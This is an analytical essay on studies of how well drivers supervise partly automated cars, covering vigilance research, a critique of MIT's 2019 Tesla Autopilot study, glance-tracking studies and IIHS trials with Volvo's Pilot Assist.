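# Weighing Conflicting Studies of How Well People Supervise Partly Automated Systems

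## Supervising a partly automated car: the terms and the dispute

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and stay ready to act. Engineers call it Level 2, and Tesla's Autopilot is probably the best-known example. The car's safety depends on both the software and the person supervising it, and researchers disagree about how well people do that job. Some report drivers who stay alert, while others report drivers who look away, pick up a phone or react late. The same question now arises for people who supervise AI software agents, which also work well most of the time and can fail with little warning.

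### What the system does and what it leaves to the driver

The levels come from *J3016* (2021), the standard vocabulary for driving automation published by the engineering society SAE International. SAE divides the moment-to-moment work of driving into six parts: steering; speeding up and slowing down; monitoring the surroundings for objects and events; responding to them; planning manoeuvres; and making the car conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both and the limited detection they require, such as finding the lane markings or the car ahead. The driver does the rest and must also supervise the system. Level 3 is the first level at which the system does all the monitoring and responding while it is on.

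Level 2 systems have mostly operated on easy roads. SAE Update (2022), the society's magazine, describes typical conditions as free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather, though the latest systems by then allowed hands-free driving.

SAE's list of the driver's duties, which Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces, includes deciding when to switch the system on and off and taking over the entire task immediately whenever necessary. A level describes a role, and people can neglect a role. The standard's summary, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), gives the example of someone who stops monitoring the road with adaptive cruise control on but "still has the role of driver". A regulator can therefore learn from the term "Level 2" what the driver ought to be doing, but needs experiments and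 observation to learn what drivers actually do.

Supervising a car differs from driving it. A person who steers gets constant feedback, because the car drifts a little, the hands correct it, and a lapse of attention soon shows up as a wobble. A supervisor has no such reminder, and must keep comparing what the car is doing with what it should be doing, acting only when the two differ. This includes judging whether the car is about to brake by itself for a hazard ahead. One Tesla user in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described watching both the system and the traffic as "almost 2 sets of drivers".

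Tesla has compared Autopilot to the automation that airline pilots have supervised for decades. Stephen Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, objected to the comparison in Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*. A pilot at cruising altitude usually has minutes to work out what has gone wrong, with checklists and a crew to help, while Casner estimates that a driver has about one second.

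### Mackworth's clock

Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare, unpredictable signals over a long period. Research on it began during the Second World War, after British airborne radar observers searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a flight wore on. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, points out that the observers had extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find the cause.

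Mackworth built a simple stand-in for the radar screen, a blank clock face with a single pointer. The pointer moved 0.3 inch along the rim once a second, and occasionally moved 0.6 inch instead, according to *Vigilance*, See's 2014 literature review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Volunteers pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports twelve double jumps in twenty minutes, which works out at one movement in a hundred.

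Anyone who is ready for a double jump can see it. Yet over a two-hour watch, the volunteers' detections dropped between the first half-hour and the second, then fell more slowly after that. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the early drop at about 10 percent, which is smaller than popular retellings suggest. The volunteers also took longer to respond to the jumps they did catch, as Noyes notes in a short history of the field. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this fall in detection, or slowing of response, as time spent watching increases.

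Mackworth also tested what would help. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Feedback helped too, and amphetamines helped for a while. Shalev describes two further conditions that are more relevant to cars. In one, volunteers watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detections rose sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. In the other, Mackworth told volunteers beforehand to expect more signals when a second display showed an aircraft entering a danger zone. The briefing had no effect. The parallel with driving is loose, but an owner's manual that tells people to stay alert seems closer to the briefing, and an alarm that interrupts them closer to the telephone call.

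Psychologists still argue about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual statistical framework, separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression a signal makes on the watcher and the average impression a non-signal makes. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the watcher responds. Detections can fall because sensitivity drops or because the watcher becomes more reluctant to respond. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, stresses a further possibility, that people stop attending to the display for stretches of the watch. These causes would call for different remedies in a car, where one driver might see a stopped lorry but wait to find out whether the car will brake, and another might be daydreaming.

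### Why a driver's vigilance might decline, and why it might not

According to See, four features define a vigilance task. The task is continuous and lasts at least half an hour. The signals are weak but perceptible to a person who is alert to them. They come rarely and without warning. The watcher's actions do not affect when they come.

A long motorway trip under Level 2 fits the first and third of these well. It fits the second in part: a stopped lorry is hardly a weak signal, but the early sign of trouble may be only that the car has not begun to slow. In *Underload on the Road*, a review that counts Levels 1 to 3 as partial automation and not just Level 2, McWilliams and Ward (2021) explain why such a trip should wear attention down. They describe underload, a state in which a task demands so little that the person's arousal falls and they disengage. Performance plotted against mental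 load forms an upside-down U, so drivers do badly with too little to do as well as with too much. Having too much to do produces active fatigue. Passive fatigue sets in when a task drains attention by requiring almost nothing except keeping watch. The mind may also wander, perhaps to keep boredom off. McWilliams and Ward found no agreement among researchers on whether passive fatigue or mind-wandering causes the poor performance, and suspect that the two may occur together.

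Better automation could make this worse. Casner reports that pilots found it tiring to follow a system that was performing well, and NASA's researchers concluded that the more foolproof the automation became, the harder it was to monitor. Antonio Loro, an urban planner, says in Undark's *The Real Flaw in Tesla’s Autopilot* that many uneventful miles build drivers' trust and persuade them that they can relax.

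The analogy with the clock is weakest on the fourth feature. Mackworth's volunteers could not choose when to watch or control the pointer. Drivers can switch the system off before a junction they distrust, or take the wheel for ten minutes because they are bored. Hancock (2013), in *In search of vigilance*, argued that the decrement is best understood as a reasonable adjustment by people forced to monitor, not as a loss of capacity. If that is right, the decrement should be weaker in people who supervise by choice. Drivers also learn a system's faults. The Tesla users in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* found its behaviour inconsistent even on familiar routes, and supervisors have plenty to do when a car makes a mistake every few miles.

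But drivers can also choose to switch the system on because they are tired or want to answer a message. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins told Scientific American that nobody would buy a partly automated car just to monitor the automation, and that people would buy one to do more of the eating and phoning they already do at the wheel.

Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, reserve the word "vigilance" for low-intensity watching, such as driving down a long, straight, nearly empty highway. Driving in a city at rush hour, with lights, pedestrians and other cars all changing at once, requires what they call sustained attention. By this distinction, supervising the same Level 2 system is a different task on the motorway than in town. It is therefore reasonable to expect the vigilance decrement on long, quiet drives in a reliable car, but it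 is much less certain on short or busy drives, or in a car that often errs. Because reliability matters, a finding about one version of the software may not hold for the next.

### Five things that studies measure

Researchers who say that they study "attention" in Level 2 cars may be recording any of five things.

Some studies measure arousal and mental load, using heart rate, brain activity or questionnaires on which drivers rate how demanding the trip was. A low score is hard to interpret by itself, since carmakers advertise a less stressful drive. Other studies record where drivers look, usually as the share of time their eyes are on the road ahead. Others count secondary tasks, such as using a phone or eating, that are neither driving nor supervising. Doing these tasks is different from a vigilance decrement, because a driver can pick up a phone in the first minute of a trip. McWilliams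 and Ward therefore left out studies that allowed such tasks, to isolate the effect of having too little to do.

Other researchers test whether drivers detect hazards. They may stage an emergency, such as a parked van pulling out, and time the response, or they may ask the driver to press a button whenever a light flashes or a small motor buzzes against the skin. McWilliams and Ward describe a trade-off in how often to present these events. Frequent events may keep drivers alert who would otherwise have drifted off, but one or two events per person leave the statistics weak. Staged emergencies are also hard to run safely outside a simulator. The last outcome is whether drivers crash. It matters most, but crashes are too rare to measure in an experiment of ordinary size.

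Suppose a woman is an hour into a drive on an empty motorway. Her eyes have hardly left the road and her phone is in her bag, but she is thinking about a quarrel at work. A van has stopped in her lane, and the car does not slow down. She brakes a second and a half late, which at 110 km/h adds about 45 metres, and swerves into the next lane, which happens to be clear. She would look like an excellent supervisor in eye-tracking data or a count of secondary tasks, but she would fail a hazard test. She would not appear in crash records, because she did not crash.

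It therefore helps to identify a study's target quantity, which is the exact effect it estimates, including the outcome, the people studied and what they are compared with. The comparison is easy to overlook. A vigilance decrement is a difference between the same people early and late in a watch, whereas many driving studies compare people using the system with people driving by hand. A driver whose reactions are slow from the first minute but get no slower shows no decrement, yet may still react more slowly than someone who is steering. One study could report "no loss of vigilance" in that driver and another "impaired vigilance", and both could be correct.

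### The dispute, and what depends on it

A prominent 2019 MIT study reported that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot stayed vigilant. Many other studies have reported more distraction under Level 2, or drivers missing hazards or responding to them late. Some experiments on real roads found no difference between supervising and driving by hand. Part of the conflict may come from differences in what the studies measured and compared, since findings about glances and emergency braking can differ without contradicting each other. But some of these studies are presented as answering the same question, so part of the conflict may remain.

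Regulators cannot wait indefinitely for the dispute to be settled. A rule that permits a Level 2 system on condition that the driver supervises it relies on the driver doing so. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (ETSC, 2026), EU member states may soon vote, possibly on 15 December 2026, on whether to approve one such system, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the company now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving". Shu (2026) reported in July, in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*, that the EU already requires distraction warning systems in all new cars, which makes cabin cameras and sensors necessary.

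If the main problem is that drivers look away, such warnings address it directly. If drivers look at the road and still miss the van, an eye-tracking camera will not detect the problem, and regulators would have to restrict where the system can operate or require it to handle more hazards without the driver's help.

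## The 2019 MIT study that found Autopilot drivers stayed vigilant

In the spring of 2019, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) group led by the AI researcher Lex Fridman released *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, probably the best-known evidence that people supervise a partly automated car well. The researchers examined more than 8,000 tricky moments on real roads and found none in which the driver reacted late or failed to react. They took all of those moments from disengagements, when the automation switches off, and that choice is the main reason the study is hard to interpret.

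### The cars and the drivers

The recordings came from the MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology programme. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017), which describes the programme's methods, lists 29 cars, of which 23 were Tesla Model S or Model X. Each car had three webcams, pointed at the driver's face, the driver's body and the road ahead, and some had a fourth pointed at the instrument panel. A recorder in the boot started whenever the car did, and also stored the car's position, its movements and the messages on its internal data network. Drivers did not have to switch anything on or perform any tasks.

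The programme ran two naturalistic studies at the same time, both of which recorded people driving as they chose, with no set tasks. In the longer study, owners let MIT install recording equipment in their cars and drove with it for more than a year. In the shorter one, MIT lent people an instrumented car to commute in for about four weeks.

Owners came to the programme through flyers, social networks, forums, online referrals and word of mouth. MIT paid them for the time they spent on installation, maintenance visits and questionnaires.

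The number of people who drove the Teslas is less certain. The methods paper counts 122 drivers across all makes of car. A USA Today report from an earlier stage of the work, which appears in Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, mentions 34 Tesla owners in 22 cars, because some couples shared a car. The calculations below use both 34 drivers and 21; the lower figure would mean about one regular driver per car.

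### How the coders arrived at zero

The cars in the 2019 analysis covered 323,384 miles, and Autopilot was on for 34.8% of them, or about 112,500 miles. The researchers annotated 18,928 disengagements, about one for every six miles on Autopilot. They judged that slightly under half involved a "tricky situation", their term for a challenging scenario. Several coders then judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded to it in time, continuing until they agreed.

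The paper's abstract reports 8,729 tricky situations. *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, reports 8,682, but the difference of 47 is too small to matter. Rei also breaks down the total. In 90.6% of the situations (about 7,870), the driver acted early enough to prevent the situation from arising. In 4.5% (about 390), the driver reacted promptly once it had arisen. The remaining 4.9% (about 425) were classed as "other". There were no slow responses or missed detections.

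The "other" category matters more. The abstract describes drivers as functionally vigilant "in all cases", so the coders evidently saw no failures in that category. But if a stricter coder had found a late response in 1% of its events, the study would have reported four failures instead of none. The coding was also subjective, according to the abstract. When coders work until they agree, they produce one verdict per event, which doesn't show how close the call was.

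They also had to work out why a driver took over. In Fridman's interview *Elon Musk* (2019), which followed the paper's release, Tesla's chief executive said the company tries to separate takeovers for convenience from those caused by Autopilot not working properly. Fridman asked how anyone could tell the difference when a driver might only be leaving the motorway. His question also applies to the anticipatory responses in his own study. A driver who takes the wheel for an exit, seconds before a lane closure he has not noticed, looks on video much like a driver who saw the closure coming.

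The coders were measuring what the researchers called functional vigilance. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist who wrote the most detailed critique of the study, quotes their definition in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*. The definition covers the ability to detect critical signals and to "self-regulate when and where to switch" from driving to supervising. A driver who turns Autopilot off before every junction and set of roadworks does perfectly on this measure without ever having to notice anything unexpected.

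That is a sensible way to use an imperfect system, and it is worth measuring. But a count of timely takeovers does not show whether drivers got worse as a watch went on, which is what Mackworth measured with his clock. Many of these watches may also have been short. A disengagement every six miles is one every six minutes at 60 mph, whereas Mackworth's volunteers got worse between the first half-hour and the second. There is also no equivalent figure for manual driving, since nobody can disengage from it. Fridman told Musk that the result goes against what many would predict from the research on vigilance. It conflicts with that research only if "functional vigilance" means nearly the same thing as vigilance, and the definition suggests that it does not.

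### Hazards that leave no record

Suppose Autopilot is on and the car ahead brakes hard while the driver is reading a message. Autopilot brakes too, and the driver never looks up. Autopilot stays on, so there is no disengagement for a coder to examine, and the lapse does not appear in the data. If the driver had looked up and braked, that would have disengaged Autopilot, and the study would have counted the event as a success.

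Nearly all unnoticed hazards should end like this one. A crash can happen only if the driver misses the hazard and the automation mishandles it, and even then the car may get through by luck. American drivers crash once in several hundred thousand miles, while the drivers in this study met a tricky situation about every 13 miles on Autopilot. A sample of disengagements therefore routinely includes a driver's successes, but it includes a failure only if the situation becomes serious enough to disengage the automation.

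The invented figures below show the effect. Two groups of drivers each meet 1,000 hazards with Autopilot on. For simplicity, drivers promptly take over whenever they notice a hazard, and any hazard they miss passes harmlessly.

| | Attentive group | Inattentive group |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards met with Autopilot on | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed, and the driver takes over | 990 | 700 |
| Not noticed, and nothing happens | 10 | 300 |
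| Events in a sample of disengagements | 990 | 700 |
| Late or missed responses in that sample | 0 | 0 |
| True share of hazards missed | 1% | 30% |

The inattentive group misses thirty times as many hazards, but a study of disengagements would find no failures in either group, even if each group faced a million hazards. The only visible difference is that inattentive drivers take over less often per hazard, and researchers could detect this only by counting hazards independently of what the driver did.

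Real data would be less clear-cut than this. Autopilot sometimes switches itself off, and the video would then probably show a late response from a driver who was not watching. The zero is some evidence of vigilance in those cases, although the published breakdown does not separate them from takeovers that the driver chose. The selection also leaves out some good supervision. A driver who sees the brake lights, moves a foot to the pedal and lets the car slow itself has supervised well, but there is no disengagement to record. So the study could not have established whether the MIT drivers were inattentive, and the selection problem is no evidence that they were.

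The researchers had recordings that could have answered the question. In the methods paper, Fridman and colleagues complain that earlier naturalistic studies analysed short episodes around crashes and near-crashes and left most of the driving unexamined. They propose using computer vision to analyse whole trips, including the long stretches when the car is driving itself. The 2019 analysis again covered short episodes, this time around disengagements. Coders could instead have taken random stretches with Autopilot on, marked the hazards using only the road-facing camera, and then checked the face camera to see whether the driver had noticed each one.

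### What zero failures can prove

A commenter on Rei's summary objected that nobody should believe a flat 0% without a confidence interval. The objection holds even if the reader ignores the selection problem.

Suppose each tricky situation has the same probability p of a late or missed response, independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n situations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such studies. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large samples the limit is very nearly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. With 8,682 situations, the limit is 3/8,682, or about 0.035%, which is one failure in roughly 2,900 situations.

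But the events are not independent. They came from two or three dozen people, and someone who is careful on Monday is usually careful on Tuesday. After a few dozen observations of the same careful driver, the next one adds little. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which repeated observations of the same people reduce the effective sample size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

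Here m is the average number of events per driver. The within-driver correlation, ρ, is 0 if two events from one driver are no more alike than events from two different drivers, and 1 if each driver always performs the same way. With 21 drivers, m is about 413. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 412 × 0.05, or about 21.6. Dividing 8,682 by 21.6 gives an effective sample of about 400 events, which raises the upper limit to 3/400, or about 0.75%.

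The value of 0.05 is an assumption. Nobody can estimate ρ from these data, because without any failures there is no variation between drivers to measure. The limit depends heavily on it:

| Within-driver correlation | Upper limit with 21 drivers | Upper limit with 34 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent events) | 0.035% | 0.035% |
| 0.01 | 0.18% | 0.12% |
| 0.05 | 0.75% | 0.47% |
| 0.2 | 3% | 2% |
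| 1 (each driver counts once) | 13% | 8% |

These percentages all look small, but they imply very different numbers of failures per year. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on Autopilot, and meets tricky situations as often as these drivers did, would meet about 770 of them a year. That person would respond late or not at all about once in four years if the failure rate were 0.035%, and about six times a year if it were 0.75%. Most of those failures would end harmlessly, but a regulator would want to know which rate was closer to the truth, and the study is compatible with both.

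The bottom row of the table instead gives an upper limit on the share of drivers who might be prone to responding late. If 13% of Tesla owners were such drivers, a random sample of 21 owners would have a one in twenty chance of including none of them. MIT's drivers were volunteers, so even 13% is an optimistic limit for owners in general. Fridman described his sample to Musk as "just a small subset" and raised the criticism that vigilance might suffer in a small minority of drivers. Musk replied that the software was improving so fast that the issue would soon be moot. He expected that by 2020 at the latest, human intervention would make the car less safe. In 2026, the Tesla system that EU countries were considering for approval still required a supervising driver.

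None of these limits corrects for the selection problem. In the invented table, the inattentive group has 700 disengagements and no failures, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.43%, even though its members miss 30% of hazards. The limit is correct for the disengagements in the sample, but it doesn't apply to all the hazards the drivers faced.

### No crashes in 112,500 miles

The Drive notes that the dataset contained no crashes, but this is very weak evidence that Autopilot doesn't raise the crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla MIT study concludes that drivers maintain vigilance when using Autopilot* cites a US average of one crash per 436,000 miles for all vehicles. At that rate, 112,500 miles would produce 0.26 crashes on average, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.26), or about 77%. If Autopilot doubled the crash rate, the chance would still be about 60%.

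An accident-free sample is even more likely at the rates Tesla reports. Teslarati gives the company's rate for the last quarter of 2018 as one accident per 2.91 million miles on Autopilot. If that is right, a sample of this size would have a 96% chance of containing no accidents. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* gives a rate of one crash per 4.85 million miles for the last quarter of 2022, which raises the chance to 98%. These rates measure different things and come from different mixtures of roads, but only their rough size matters here.

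By the rule of three, the absence of crashes rules out only crash rates above about one per 37,500 miles, nearly twelve times the US average. A study would need about 1.3 million miles without a crash to show that drivers on Autopilot crash less often than average.

Teslarati reported that the study's data came from over 1 billion miles of driving by Tesla owners, about 3,000 times the true distance. Some readers may therefore have thought the study had far more data than it did.

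### The critics' case

*Unpacking The MIT Autopilot Study*, the notes to an episode of the Autonocast podcast, says the paper attracted "considerable controversy". Niedermeyer co-hosts the podcast, so the episode and his article are not independent assessments.

His main complaint is that the programme recruited participants partly through online forums, including Tesla Motors Club, which he describes as intensely pro-Tesla. He suspects that many of the club's members own Tesla shares, and that volunteers from the forum would drive more carefully than usual for a study that might vindicate Autopilot. He offers no figures for this, but the worry is reasonable, because people who agree to have a camera pointed at their face for a year are probably more careful than average, whatever they think of Tesla.

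An anonymous Slashdot commenter, who said he was one of the drivers, gave a small piece of evidence on the other side. He said he had answered a flyer at a Tesla service centre and thought about the cameras perhaps 1% of the time. One anonymous account cannot settle the matter, and people may drive differently under observation without being aware of it.

Niedermeyer also objects that MIT screened and trained its participants, but this objection is weaker. According to Fridman and colleagues, the checks of criminal and driving records and the training applied to people who borrowed MIT's own cars for a month. The training lasted about an hour and a half, including at least 30 minutes on a motorway, and covered features including Volvo's Pilot Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise, but not Autopilot. Reports on the Tesla part of the programme describe people driving their own cars. The screening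 and training therefore probably had little or no effect on the Autopilot result, although they would matter for a study of the Volvos or Cadillacs.

The group released the paper without peer review. Niedermeyer reports that Fridman blocked Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, on Twitter after she suggested he seek peer review. A good reviewer might well have asked about hazards that did not lead to a disengagement. The earlier methods paper was peer reviewed and published in the journal IEEE Access, according to Fridman's page on the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study*, but it contains no findings about vigilance on Autopilot.

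The last charge concerns Musk more than the researchers. The project's own summary, reproduced in a forum thread called *mit study shows humans remain vigilant on autopilot*, was cautious, with drivers "in this dataset" described as appearing to maintain "a relatively high degree of functional vigilance". Musk quoted the paper on Twitter as support for Autopilot and, by Niedermeyer's account, left out the researchers' warnings against sweeping conclusions. Niedermeyer accepts that the researchers were not to blame for this.

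Both men had reasons to be biased, and both addressed them. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter too, that this had affected his view of the work, and that he had not given Fridman space in the article to respond. According to a note at the end of the article, he also had a book about Tesla on the way. Fridman says that Tesla never funded his research and that he has never owned a Tesla car or Tesla shares. The money came from a consortium whose full members may use the data for their own purposes. Tesla offered him the Musk interview, but only after the paper was out, and he used his introduction to disagree with Musk about cameras that monitor the driver, which Fridman expected to be helpful. It is generally hard to know how far to discount evidence for interests like these, but neither man's motives affect the arithmetic or the selection problem.

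### Do drivers regulate themselves?

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* covers nearly 19,000 disengagements by people who drove their own cars on roads they had chosen, many of the drivers for months. It contains useful information about how people decide when to use the system, which an experiment with one or two staged emergencies per person can't show much about. However, it cannot show how often drivers miss things.

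The researchers were also open about many of the study's limits. According to The Drive, they warned that Tesla owners are "tech savvy" and that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenagers. They acknowledged that problems might emerge over longer periods than they had studied, and that it was difficult to annotate tricky situations, measure functional vigilance and connect it to actual safety.

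Their most interesting suggestion, in Rei's summary, is that the drivers did so well because they learned the system's limits by using it, and because tricky situations came up often enough to stop them from trusting it too much. The commenter who said he took part had learned, for example, that Autopilot handled hill crests badly, and he attributed many of his disengagements to that. On motorways he left it on most of the time but watched for stopped cars, construction zones and exits.

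If the second explanation is correct, drivers should become less vigilant as the software improves. Most of the miles in the study were driven on old versions, and fewer than a quarter of the cars had second-generation Autopilot hardware, when Tesla was about to release the third. Drivers have more reason to keep watching when trouble occurs every 13 miles than when it occurs every 1,300. The finding could be correct for the cars of 2016 to 2018 but unreliable for those on sale now.

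Niedermeyer draws a less comfortable conclusion from the MIT researchers' suggestion that experimenting outside the system's proven conditions may help drivers learn its faults. After Joshua Brown died when his Tesla hit a turning lorry with Autopilot on, the US National Transportation Safety Board found, among other problems, that the car let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did not monitor them adequately. If the researchers are right, a restriction that prevents some crashes might also remove some of the experience that keeps drivers watchful. Otherwise, drivers are running a risk and learning nothing useful from it.

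Niedermeyer quotes Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users and are caused by complacency rather than a failure to understand the system, which fits badly with the first explanation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because experienced users may also drive most of the miles. To test the idea, researchers would have to follow the same drivers through several software updates, count the hazards from the road camera, and see whether drivers notice fewer of them as the car makes fewer mistakes. Later work went partway by using the programme's recordings to measure where drivers looked, and Electrek reported that it found a noticeable drop in attention when Autopilot was on.

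## Video studies of drivers on ordinary roads

After the 2019 paper, researchers at MIT's AgeLab went back to the programme's Tesla recordings to study where drivers looked. Other groups lent people partly automated cars for several weeks and filmed them on their usual roads. Most of this work found that drivers looked away more, or did more things unrelated to driving, when the automation was on. But the samples were small, and in one study most of the differences disappeared when the researchers used a different set of manual driving for comparison.

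### Where drivers look

*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers' glances before and after they switched Autopilot off. Off-road glances fell from 36% with Autopilot on to 24% afterwards. Drivers had no hands on the wheel before a third of the disengagements, although Tesla requires drivers to keep their hands on it.

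The group then built a statistical model of how long each glance lasts and where the eyes go next, using 290 non-emergency disengagements on highways. Morando, Gershon and colleagues reported in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021) that drivers with Autopilot on made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving. They looked most often, and for longest, down or at the centre screen for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. They did not compensate by looking at the road for longer between those glances.

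Long glances matter more than the total time a driver spends looking away. If a hazard is equally likely to appear at any moment, the chance that it appears during a glance is proportional to the glance's length, L. The driver then doesn't see it for another L/2 on average, so the expected delay from a glance grows with L². Four one-second glances take as much time as one four-second glance, but the long one causes four times as much expected delay. A hazard that appears during a four-second glance goes unseen for two seconds on average, and a car travelling at 110 km/h covers 61 metres in that time.

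Part of the difference between 36% and 24% may come from driving conditions rather than Autopilot. Drivers usually take the wheel for a reason, such as an exit or heavier traffic, that would also keep their eyes on the road for the next few seconds. The moments after a disengagement are therefore a poor sample of manual driving.

Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* by discarding every recording in which the level of automation changed. They analysed 10,139 periods of touchscreen use in more than 100 cars from Mercedes-Benz's own test fleet, with a camera behind the wheel tracking the driver's eyes. Glances at the screen lasted 20% longer on average under Level 2 than in manual driving, and the odds of a glance longer than two seconds were 3.6 times as high. With adaptive cruise control, which manages speed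 but does not steer, glances were 12% longer than in manual driving and the odds of a long one were 2.7 times as high. In summarising the Autopilot model, Ebel and colleagues reported a 425% rise in such long glances, which implies that only about 4% lasted that long in manual driving.

The Mercedes result is unflattering to the company's own product, so bias in its favour is less of a worry than usual with a carmaker's data. The sample is a bigger problem, because the drivers were employees in test cars and only 714 of the 10,139 spells took place under Level 2. The statistical model also groups the spells by trip rather than by driver, so the results are less precise than they look if a few employees made many of the trips.

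How quickly attention falls also matters. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), the AgeLab researchers followed 16 Tesla owners from the moment they switched Autopilot on. Glances down and to the centre screen immediately rose above 18%, and the share of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Both then stayed at about the new level until the driver was ready to take over again, so this isn't a vigilance decrement, which would have grown worse over time. People seem to change what they do once the car starts steering, and some may have switched Autopilot on because they already wanted to do something else.

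Drivers who look away for longer are more likely to miss a hazard, but glance data cannot show whether a driver who is watching the road would notice one. Research linking two-second glances to crashes also comes mostly from manual driving, where the car may do nothing while the driver looks away. The glance studies don't directly contradict the 2019 result, because drivers could look away more often and still take over in time whenever they did take over.

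### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

In a field trial, the AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research non-profit funded by American car insurers, lent volunteers around Boston a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and told them to drive it as they would their own. The S90 had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers and requires the driver to hold the wheel.

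*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reported the first results. After a month with Pilot Assist, the ten Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, which meant handling a phone or the car's controls, or taking both hands off the wheel. IIHS then found mistakes in how its coders had labelled the video. It had all the Volvo footage recoded and dropped ten other drivers, who had used a Range Rover, because nobody had checked their footage in the same way. The corrected paper, which Reagan and colleagues published in 2021, reported a larger effect. After a month, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of inattention, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS was open about the error, but the results from the same footage of the same ten people differed noticeably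 depending on who labelled it.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to three groups of drivers. Group A was the original ten, reanalysed with a slightly broader definition of distraction. Group B had ten new drivers and Group C had nine. Coders marked every second in which a driver handled a phone, worked the car's screen or buttons, ate, groomed or reached for something. The analysis covered about 139 hours of driving at more than 25 mph on motorway-type roads.

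The table below gives the share of time drivers spent on any of these activities. The last two columns pool the paper's figures for each fortnight, weighting them by hours of driving. For group A with Pilot Assist, for example, the calculation is (1.6 × 5.7% + 1.0 × 18.8%) / 2.6, or 10.7%.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, whole month | Manual driving, whole month |
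|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% of 1.6 hours | 18.8% of 1.0 hour | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% of 2.4 hours | 24.7% of 0.6 hours | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% of 18.0 hours | 33.7% of 7.9 hours | 32.4% | 17.0% |

When Pilot Assist was on, distraction in groups A and B more than tripled from the first two weeks to the next two. Reagan and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers relax as they come to trust the system. In group C, distraction stayed near a third all month, and they suggest that some people may adapt almost at once.

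The figures for the second fortnight are based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from 36 minutes with Pilot Assist on, divided among at most ten people. Nearly all of the distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, which took up less than nine minutes in total. The average and spread of the episode lengths imply that at least one episode lasted nearly three minutes. Without it, the figure would drop to about 17%, so a single episode could account for much of the apparent change in the group.

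The increase may also reflect who was still using the system. All three groups used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight, and the researchers describe some drivers who tried it cautiously and then gave it up. If the cautious drivers stop and the relaxed ones carry on, average distraction rises even though no driver has become more distracted.

Comparing the groups is harder still. A software update in June 2017, between groups A and B, let the automatic steering stay on through tunnels, curves and stretches with poor lane markings, where it used to drop out. Another in July 2018, before group C started, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The Volvo dealership installed both during routine maintenance, without the researchers asking for them. For group C, the researchers themselves began recruiting people by how many motorway miles they drove, and changed the training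 to stress the benefits of the automation, whereas groups A and B had heard more about its limits. Any of these changes could explain why group C used Pilot Assist so much more and was so much more distracted with it on. Group C's drivers were also somewhat more distracted when driving by hand, which suggests they were different sorts of drivers to begin with.

The kind of distraction matters too. Over all their driving, drivers in group C held a phone 9.0% of the time but were seen typing on it or otherwise manipulating it only 0.5% of the time. A driver holding a phone has one hand occupied but may still be watching the road.

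IIHS said in its press release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that all three groups engaged in distracting activities more often with Pilot Assist than without it, whether they used it "a lot or hardly at all". Over the whole month, that is true only of group C. Groups A and B were slightly less distracted with Pilot Assist on, even if hours with adaptive cruise control count as driving "without it". For all 29 drivers combined, the share of distracted driving was 28.5% with Pilot Assist and 14.6% by hand, but the nine people in group C supplied 82% of the automated hours.

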